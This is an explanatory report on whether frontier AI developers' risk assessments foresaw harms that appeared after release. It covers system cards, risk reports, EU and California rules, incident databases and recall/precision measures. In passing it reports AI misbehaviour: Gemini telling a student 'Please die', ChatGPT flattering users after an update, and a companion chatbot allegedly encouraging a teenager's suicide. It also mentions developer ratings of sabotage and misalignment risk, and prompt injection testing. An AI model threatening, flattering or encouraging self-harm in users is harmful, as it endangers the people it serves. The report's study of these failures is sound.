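# Did developers foresee the harms? Comparing frontier AI risk assessments with what happened after release

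## What AI developers publish about risk before releasing a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies usually carry out a pre-release risk assessment, in which staff try to work out what harm the model could cause, test for some of it, decide whether to release the model, and publish their findings. The best-known product of this work is the system card, a public document released with the model that covers its risks, safety tests and safeguards. Readers can compare the card with the harms that appear once many people are using the model to see how much the company foresaw. This is difficult, partly because companies do not write these documents as forecasts.

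### Risk, harm and incident

Comparing a risk assessment with later events requires distinguishing between risk, incident and harm. A loose stair carpet in a block of flats creates a risk, which is the chance that someone will trip and the range of injuries that could follow. If a tenant trips and breaks a wrist, the fall is the incident and the broken wrist is the harm. If the tenant trips but catches the rail, that is a near miss. A landlord who had written "carpet loose, someone may fall" in an inspection book had identified the risk, but he had not predicted that particular fall and may never have fixed the carpet. His note would not necessarily be wrong if nobody ever fell.

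The EU's AI Act defines risk in the safety sense, as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). Business standards often define it more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the safety sense with a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, so a lost contract would also count as a risk. Only the safety sense is much use for judging whether a developer foresaw harm to people.

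An AI incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI-generated picture that spread on Twitter. Several news outlets wrongly reported an explosion at the Pentagon because of it, and the US stock market briefly dropped. The harm was indirect because it also depended on people posting the picture and editors believing it.

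### How a company assesses a model

Companies' practices differ. The most detailed public description of the steps in assessing risk is probably the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that sell the most advanced models in the EU. A company that signs the code agrees to identify the risks from its model, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this cycle at least once before the model reaches the market.

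Signatories begin by listing the risks a model could pose. They must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as incident databases and lessons from earlier models. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it might come about. This step is very important because most later tests can only measure what someone thought to write down. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

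Developers then test the model. Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate directed tests from exploratory ones. In a directed test, evaluators pick a harm, decide how to measure it, and count how often it occurs. For privacy, they might send a model thousands of prompts designed to draw out personal details from its training data and record how often its output includes them. Software can do most of this. In an exploratory test, people probe the model without a fixed target and may find harms that nobody had listed.

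Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully before users can, may take either form. Companies also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The code requires some open-ended testing in addition to the planned tests, to catch unexpected behaviour.

Rauh and colleagues collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and sorted them by six areas of harm. The great majority tested only text, and several kinds of risk had hardly any tests. Most evaluations also looked at a model's outputs in isolation and left out what happens when a person uses it. This last gap seems the most serious for predicting harms, because a harm such as emotional dependence on a chatbot cannot be found in any single answer. The review covered only English-language work, and the contents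 of system cards have changed since 2023.

Companies bring in outsiders for part of the testing. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. If a signatory of the EU code uses no independent evaluator, it has to justify this in its report to the regulator.

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, described in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic would consider another threshold, for AI research, crossed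 if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly related to automated research.

Deciding that a model has crossed one of these thresholds is largely a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question.

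The release decision stays with the company. Under the EU code, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error, using criteria that it wrote and must justify. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting release plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

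The code allows a developer to state its conclusion about risk either as a verbal rating, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros. The numerical form is easier to check later because it is much clearer what events would show it was wrong.

### From model cards to risk reports

The model card is the oldest of the public documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper. It is a short document meant to help developers choosing a model understand what the model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was not enough because people use a model inside a product, with an interface, filters and connections to other software, and much of the risk arises there. Meta's researchers had made a similar argument under the name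 "system-level transparency".

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and it and Anthropic have since usually published one with each major release. The public should learn from a system card what the company tested, what it found and what it did about it. The GPT-5 card covers the model's abilities, its limits, and safety tests from before and after deployment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 discusses at length red-teaming and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

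A search for documents titled "system card" would miss some risk assessments and turn up many documents on other subjects. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that Google puts much of the same material into documents it still calls model cards, and that Microsoft uses "Transparency Notes". Meta's library of 22 system cards is mostly about how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. System cards also have no standard structure, so two companies' cards may not be comparable risk by risk. And a card describes a model as it stood on a certain date, while companies keep changing models after release, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

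The periodic risk report is newer. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first one under its revised policy, and it plans another every three to six months, whether or not a model comes out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as a whole, including those that only its own staff use, and it weighs the safeguards together with the models' abilities. The public should learn from it how dangerous the company thinks its activities are overall. For each of four catastrophic risks Anthropic gave a rating:

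| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up progress dangerously | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

When a company publishes risk reports repeatedly, readers can compare its latest judgement with its earlier ones. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) says that Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low". The report also disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of the format, changed his mind because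 Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His approval depends on the presumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

Outsiders can test that presumption only in part. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR has done some independent checking. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the February report. But Anthropic commits to a full external review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the cuts are so large that a public reader could not judge the conclusions. Its trust can also request a review.

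Anthropic also limits its risk reports to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and separate research. The reports are therefore almost no help on fraud, privacy loss or bad medical advice, which make up much of the harm ordinary users might encounter. The system card remains the main source on those risks.

### What the law requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. In the EU, the central provision is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; secure the model against cyberattack; and report serious incidents without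 undue delay.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now demand information, order a model off the market, or fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but officials describe technical talks with companies as their first choice (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

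The code of practice is still voluntary. Signing it is one recognised way for a company to show that it complies with Article 55. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

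Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if the office accepts an interim version. This report would be the best source for studying what developers foresaw, because it contains the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, its risk estimates, samples from the tests, and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report is not public, and signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive material first. After release, they must report serious incidents to the office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

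California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outsiders. They may put all of this in a system card, which began as a voluntary practice.

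Large developers also send California's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), all frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The deadline is 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

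### Three questions about foresight

Under the European Commission's code, signatories must allow for possible weaknesses in their methods when they set their margin for error. One example in the code is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which signatories can take into account only if somebody has measured it.

One measure of how well developers foresee harms is the share of harms appearing after release that they had named beforehand. Comparing this share across generations of models would show whether developers are getting better at foreseeing harms. A further question is whether they choose which harms to fix based on severity or publicity, since they cannot fix everything at once and the most publicized harms may not be the most severe.

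## Deciding whether a harm was foreseen

Before anyone can count the harms a developer foresaw, they need a rule for what counts as foreseeing one. The landlord who wrote "carpet loose, someone may fall" foresaw his tenant's broken wrist in a weak sense. He would have foreseen it in a much stronger sense if he had worked out who was likely to fall and how often, and had then nailed the carpet down. An auditor can put similar distinctions to a developer as five tests, roughly in order of strictness:

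1. The developer named the risk type, such as fraud or harassment.
2. It described the pathway by which the harm would come about, and the victims.
3. It tested for the harm.
4. It estimated how often the harm would occur or how severe it would be.
5. It changed the release or the safeguards because of what it found.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, by Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), offers a good standard for describing how a harm could happen and who could suffer it. It proposes a short public record for each risk, stating who could be harmed, in what way, and what has to happen first. Each record also includes a citation or realistic scenario, and real examples of harmful output. The paper distinguishes a risk from a hazard, which is only a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool. On this view, a developer whose system card lists only "toxic content"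 has named a hazard rather than a risk.

The tests don't always build on one another. A developer can estimate that a risk is low without testing for it. It can also fail the last test through no fault of its own, if it tests properly, finds little, and reasonably changes nothing.

It also matters who foresaw the harm. A developer's documents show what it told the public, but its staff may have known more. When ChatGPT became flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had known about the risk but had not tested for it. Outside researchers may have described a harm years earlier, which suggests that the developer could have learned of it from their work. But researchers can overlook risks too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks in developers' model cards and in the research literature with recorded incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation,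 which both developers and researchers had given too little attention.

### Gemini tells a student to die

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework about ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini called him "a burden on society" and ended its message with "Please die. Please." His sister, who was with him, worried about what the message might have done to someone who was alone and considering self-harm. Google called the response "non-sensical", accepted that it violated company policy, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

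Google's most detailed earlier warning is in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models. The chatbot may have been running a later model by the time of the incident, so this tests what Google had foreseen about its Gemini models in general. Google had named the risk type, since harassment was on its list of content the models should not produce. Its parent company, Alphabet, had also warned investors about "harmful content" in January 2024. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes that warning in its comparison of AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in US securities filings.

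Google's account of the pathway was much less accurate. Its safety training concentrated on "harm-inducing" queries, the small share of requests likely to draw a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Google generally expected that even a model without safety training would not be very toxic unless someone prompted it to be. The student had not prompted it to be toxic. He told CBS News, in *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, that he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse and help old people.

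Google did test for harassment. It ran adversarial prompts in 12 languages and found particular room for improvement on harassment and medical advice. In a test closer to the student's situation, run during training, it had the models continue 10,000 harmless pieces of text and scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score was around 6%. This was the closest Google came to publishing an estimate of how often a chatbot would threaten a user, but readers can learn almost nothing about that rate from an automated classifier's average score, because a few terrible outputs barely change an average.

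It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the findings changed anything. Google trained the models against about 20 types of harm, and the overall rate of policy violations fell over time. But Google did not report that the weak result on harassment had delayed the release or led to any particular safeguard.

Other researchers had already described the pathway that Google thought unlikely. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) cited evidence that large models can lapse into offensive language even after seemingly innocuous prompts. It also cited a case in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot answered "I think you should". Weidinger and her colleagues worked at DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and Google drew on an earlier version of their work when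 it assessed Gemini, so the knowledge was available inside the company.

### Google's search changes and Turkish news sites

The other incident involves search ranking rather than a frontier model. It is a useful contrast because Allmendinger and colleagues found no warning about this type of incident in Alphabet's filings. In autumn 2024, independent Turkish news sites lost most of the readers who reached them through Google, and they blamed changes to its algorithms. The commonly cited figure, a fall of 60–80%, comes from a post on X by Bahadır Özgür, a journalist at the news site Gazete Duvar. Editors at other sites gave similar accounts, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey*.

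The disruption began in October, lasted about a month, and returned in late January 2025. Hayatsever and Erkoyun reported in *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* that Gazete Duvar closed that March, citing both Google's changes and inflation. Google denied targeting individual sites. Its update was mainly meant to filter out pages that used search tricks to attract clicks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action*.

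Google had named this type of risk in a document written for a different audience. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess their risks to society. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) lists 42 risk statements, including "the visibility of content on a service adversely impacts media pluralism". The report applies only to the EU, not to Turkey, and the statement barely outlines a pathway. It does not mention victims such as small outlets that depend on Google for readers and income.

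Google supported its assessment with outside studies of search results. Some looked for political bias, and another counted the different websites among the top results for 3,537 queries from Germany and the US. A search engine could do well on both measures even if a dozen small outlets in one country lost most of their readers because of an update. Google still rated the remaining risk to free expression and media pluralism on Search as low, and none of the six new or improved safeguards it planned for Search dealt with media pluralism. The rating may have been reasonable for the EU, but it is weak evidence of foresight because the studies didn't test for this kind of harm.

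Google's assessment covers the year to June 2024, before the traffic fell, but Google did not publish it until January 2025. The first reports of this kind became public only in November 2024, according to Reich and Calabrese (2025). Google can fairly claim to have named the type of risk in advance, but a Turkish editor could not have read the warning in time.

There is less evidence about what individual staff expected. Danny Sullivan, an adviser in Google's search division, said afterwards that worldwide algorithm changes can have unforeseen consequences (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Independent media outlets in Turkey condemn Google’s ‘devastating’ algorithm changes*). Outside Google, AlgorithmWatch had already raised the general question of whether anyone could identify the risks that an internet service creates for media pluralism (*Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, August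 2023).

### Vague warnings and hindsight

Alphabet's warning to investors shows how easily a company can name a risk. In one sentence, Alphabet listed harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy, cybersecurity "and other issues". In the same passage, it added that it might not identify or resolve every AI problem before it arose, which no event could disprove.

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how common such vagueness is. They had two AI models independently compare 94 incidents with the text of the earlier warning each one matched. One model judged that 46 of the warnings described the harm for the same kind of system or use, 43 described it only in general terms, and 5 did not describe it at all. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 warnings were specific. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a general description of Bing Chat making things up in long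 conversations. Tesla, by contrast, had told investors that it expected more accidents causing death or injury in its cars.

An auditor can catch a vague warning by asking which harms it would not have matched. The auditor's own categories need the same scrutiny, because broader categories raise the share of harms that count as named.

Vague warnings also make hindsight bias more likely, which is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. "Harmful content" looks like a forecast of Gemini's message to somebody who has just read that message. In January 2024 the same words could just as easily have meant pornography or bomb-making instructions. Auditors can limit the bias by setting their categories first and classifying the warnings without looking at the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their coding rules in advance and matched incidents to warnings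 using a shared list of 24 risk types.

Dating an incident by its database entry can give a developer the same undeserved credit, because the company may have added a warning after the harm began. Databases often list incidents long afterwards, with a median delay of 117 days where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. When they dated every incident by its database entry, 106 incidents wrongly gained a prior warning. An auditor could make this mistake with Gemini by citing the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists promoting self-harm among the content Google's models should not generate. Google published that report in March 2025, four months after the student received his message.

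### Recall and precision

Two standard measures can summarise a developer's record over many harms:

- Recall = harms the developer had named ÷ all harms that occurred
- Precision = named risks that occurred ÷ all named risks

Engineers use the same measures for filters. Google reports a precision of over 99% for the spam filter on its Discover feed, meaning that nearly everything it flagged as spam was spam. For foresight, the simplest unit to count is the type of risk, so a thousand scams count once, as fraud.

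In an invented example, there are 40 conceivable types of risk, and 10 of them cause harm in the year after a model's release. Developer A names 8 risks in its system card, and 6 of those cause harm. Developer B names all 40.

| | Risks named | Named risks that occurred | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 8 | 6 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Developer B | 40 | 10 | 10/10 = 100% | 10/40 = 25% |

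Developer B has perfect recall, but readers learn almost nothing from its card. Of the risks on the card, 25% occurred, the same rate as among all 40 conceivable risks. Developer A's card is informative because 75% of the risks on it occurred, compared with only 4 of the 32 it left out, or 12.5%.

A developer can improve its recall just by writing a longer list. It can also score 100% on precision by predicting only one near-certain harm, such as that the model will sometimes give false answers. Neither measure accounts for severity. A developer should warn of a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, even though the warning will almost always lower its precision.

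### When a safeguard works

Precision also wrongly treats a prevented harm as a false alarm. Suppose one of the two risks that A named but that did not occur was help with phishing emails, and that A prevented it by building a filter. Without the filter, 7 of A's 8 named risks would have occurred, and both of its scores would have been higher, with precision at 88% and recall at 64% (7 of 11).

Correcting for this requires evidence of what would have happened without the safeguard. In its EU assessment, Google distinguishes inherent risk, the risk without any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. Harms that occur after release are evidence about residual risk. Inherent risk is harder to check because Google, as it points out, launches its services with safeguards already working.

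A developer can get some evidence of whether its safeguards prevented a harm by testing a model with and without its safety training, as Google did with Gemini. It can also count what its safeguards stop. Google removed more than 10 million web addresses from Search to protect minors during one reporting period, and it treats such figures as an illustration of inherent risk. If neither kind of evidence exists, the auditor should probably mark the warning as undecided, because otherwise a developer could credit its safeguards whenever a harm it warned about didn't occur.

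### A taxonomy from 2022 as a forecast

The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues is old enough to check against events. They held workshops at DeepMind to think about what could go wrong with language models, then searched the literature for gaps. They counted 21 risks in six areas, ranging from discrimination to environmental and economic harm. A risk was "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was not but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. (The headings in the 2022 paper yield only ten of each. Derczynski and colleagues reproduce a list of 21 from an earlier version.)

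Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to become observed over time. This makes their list a forecast of sorts, although it has no dates or probabilities. For OpenAI, which released ChatGPT five months later, it was also outside foresight. This is how the ten anticipated risks have turned out:

| Risk anticipated in 2022 | Has it occurred? |
|---|---|
| Help with code for cyberattacks | Yes; by 2026 Meta was telling investors that attackers were exploiting generative AI |
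| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Yes, including scam adverts on Facebook |
| Unsafe reliance on human-like chatbots | Yes, with chatbots from several companies |
| Damage to creative economies | Yes, for news publishers |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Partly; there are recorded harms to employment, but the effect on inequality is unclear |
| Correctly inferring private traits | Unclear; incident counts combine this with other privacy harms |
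| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Unclear; incident counts combine surveillance with disinformation |
| Using users' trust to obtain private information | Unclear |
| Nudging, deceiving or manipulating users | Unclear, though ChatGPT's flattery comes close |
| Unequal access to the benefits | Hard to score, since it is a lasting condition rather than an event |

Most of the evidence for these verdicts comes from the incidents and filings that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. Four of the ten risks have clearly occurred, so the forecast's precision is at least 40%. That figure can rise but not fall, because the forecast has no end date after which a prediction would count as wrong. It is hard to judge how impressive 40% is without knowing how many equally plausible risks the researchers left out. Fraud, for example, was easy to predict because criminals try to exploit most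 new means of communication.

The taxonomy does less well if the pathway has to match too. On creative work, Weidinger and colleagues mostly had in mind models that imitate writers, and gave the example of stories in the style of Neil Gaiman. OECD's *Google AI Search Reduces Media Traffic and Revenue, Prompting Publisher Backlash* (2026) instead records that Google's AI summaries answered people's questions directly, so fewer of them clicked through to publishers such as Politico and The Economist, which lost advertising revenue. Weidinger and colleagues were right about the basic idea of a cheap substitute for human work, but wrong about the details. The pathway for the scam adverts did not match either, because they used deepfakes and the taxonomy did not cover risks that depend on combining text with other media.

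Unsafe reliance on chatbots is a closer match. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might believe a chatbot had empathy and trust it when this was unsafe. CBS News reported that in 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, and Google, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged her 14-year-old son to take his own life.

Gemini's message to the student does not count towards the forecast, because Weidinger and colleagues had listed offensive and threatening language as already observed. If anything, that makes it harder for a developer to call the message unforeseeable. Measuring the taxonomy's recall would require a reasonably complete list of the harms that language models have caused since 2022.

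## Collecting the harms that appeared after release

No list of the harms AI models have caused is complete, so auditors have to work from partial records. Most start with a public incident database, which collects news stories and other published accounts. Court filings, reports to regulators and developers' data can fill some of the gaps.

### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by human editors. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. The system must also have helped cause the harm, so editors ask whether the same thing would probably have happened without it.

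These rules leave out many failures that a developer might have warned about. A chatbot's false answer does not count if nobody relies on it, and neither does a security flaw that nobody has exploited. A made-up legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if a colleague catches it in the draft.

When several outlets cover one event, editors attach all the articles to a single record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes into the same record. Editors can record a separate event as a "variant" of the first if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. This approach works better for car crashes than for chatbots. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that even a rare error in a popular chatbot can affect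 thousands of people.

Editors also have to date each incident. They use the date of the harmful event if they can, and otherwise a later date, such as when a lawsuit was filed. Some harms have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or whether to count one incident or one for every family.

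The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works similarly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), both collections draw mainly on news and trade media, take submissions from the public, and have editors review them.

The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is much larger than the AI Incident Database because it is largely automated. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor and 1,460 in the database. The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

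The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects events from the news. A news-monitoring service groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model checks whether any of them belongs with the new one. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events, and a story that returns to the news months later may count twice. The OECD does not check whether the news reports are accurate.

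According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort about 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. An auditor who added the tracker's records to the database's would count the same cases twice.

The tracker's labels could save an auditor a lot of work, but there is little evidence that they are reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on joint answers. Several models matched the joint answers on cause and broad type of risk at least as well as the experts had matched each other. After the team improved the instructions, the best model did so on all five classifications. But the team had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, so the result probably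 looks better than it would on new cases.

### What the news leaves out

All four sources depend heavily on journalists. Atherton and McGregor expect the sources to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. Harms inside private organisations or in routine government work are less likely to appear. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any US-listed company in their study except Alphabet, which may partly reflect how closely the press follows OpenAI.

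Press attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as they become routine. In the paper's assessment, under-reporting is probably by far the larger problem.

Even a well-reported incident may not help an auditor judge a particular developer, because the story often doesn't identify the model. If a law firm doesn't say which tool generated its fake citations, editors of the AI Incident Database must not guess. This keeps the records accurate, but the auditor then has no system card to compare with the incident.

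### What 499 incidents show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which AI that produces text, images, audio or video was at fault. It leaves out the OECD monitor because that database uses software to select cases and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers coded every incident for who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong, and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

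Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The victims included women whose faces appeared in fake pornography, and companies that lost money to fraudsters imitating their executives. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%. Hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact, contributed to 56.

Li and colleagues argue that tests that look only at a model's answers mostly address harms to its users. Finding the harms to everyone else requires studying what people do with the answers, and most of the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues reviewed did not do this. Those evaluations focused on text, but text was the output in only 219 of the 499 incidents.

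The finding about non-users may not hold for harms that go unreported. Journalists are likely to report a deepfake of a politician, but a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may never tell anyone. Li and colleagues recorded one case of addiction and one of over-reliance, and they acknowledge that slow harms of this kind may fall mainly on users. They also assumed the worst when a report left out the outcome. For example, one user had a dog put down on a chatbot's advice, and they coded the case as though the advice had been wrong.

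Only six incidents were recorded as cases where the developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use. News stories seldom reveal what a developer expected, so this low count is not evidence of good foresight. Many of the incidents also did not involve the companies that publish system cards. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake sexual images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

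### Why incident counts are not rates

An auditor who wants to check a developer's estimate of how often a harm would occur needs a rate, and databases supply only counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count mixes together three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms reported

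In an invented example, the recorded incidents involving a chatbot double in a year while its use triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 10 | 6.7 |

A newspaper could correctly report that incidents had doubled, even though the recorded rate had fallen by a third. The lower recorded rate does not necessarily mean that the chatbot has become safer. If the press covered half of all harms in the first year and a quarter in the second, the true number rose from 200 to 800, and the true rate rose from 20 to about 27 per million.

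Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars, one of the few AI systems with good official data, to test how much news-based counts can reveal. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The researchers compared the monthly collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for reporting delays made little difference. The comparison was imperfect because the database also included a few crashes outside California and Teslas under human supervision.

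Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of recorded incidents stayed about the same, but the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

For most AI systems nobody publishes anything like mileage. Public-health agencies face a similar problem early in an epidemic, when they cannot count infections accurately but still have to act, and they often respond by judging which phase the epidemic has reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

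1. **No evidenced occurrence:** there are no recorded incidents, though some may have gone undetected.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and there are no effective controls.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
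6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A harm can also move back to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The researchers want experts to decide which phase a harm is in, because a formula did badly. When they applied the same rules to the news-based and official records on self-driving cars, the results agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

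They also tried the approach on 296 deepfake incidents. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, they dated the lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. They judged deepfakes to be endemic and unmitigated from then on. The six-phase formula had labelled the period "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers overruled it because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. The deepfake analysis is shakier than the work on cars because they measured availability by how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is a very rough guide to how many deepfakes people make.

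Phases could still help an auditor decide how much credit a warning deserves. A developer who warns of a harm before anyone has recorded a case shows more foresight than one who adds the harm to a system card once it is endemic.

### Harms found in users' conversations

Developers hold the production traffic of their released models, meaning users' real conversations and tasks, so they can see many failures that never reach the news. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searched this traffic for problems it had not thought to test for. AI models acting as judges looked through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it, and grouped similar cases.

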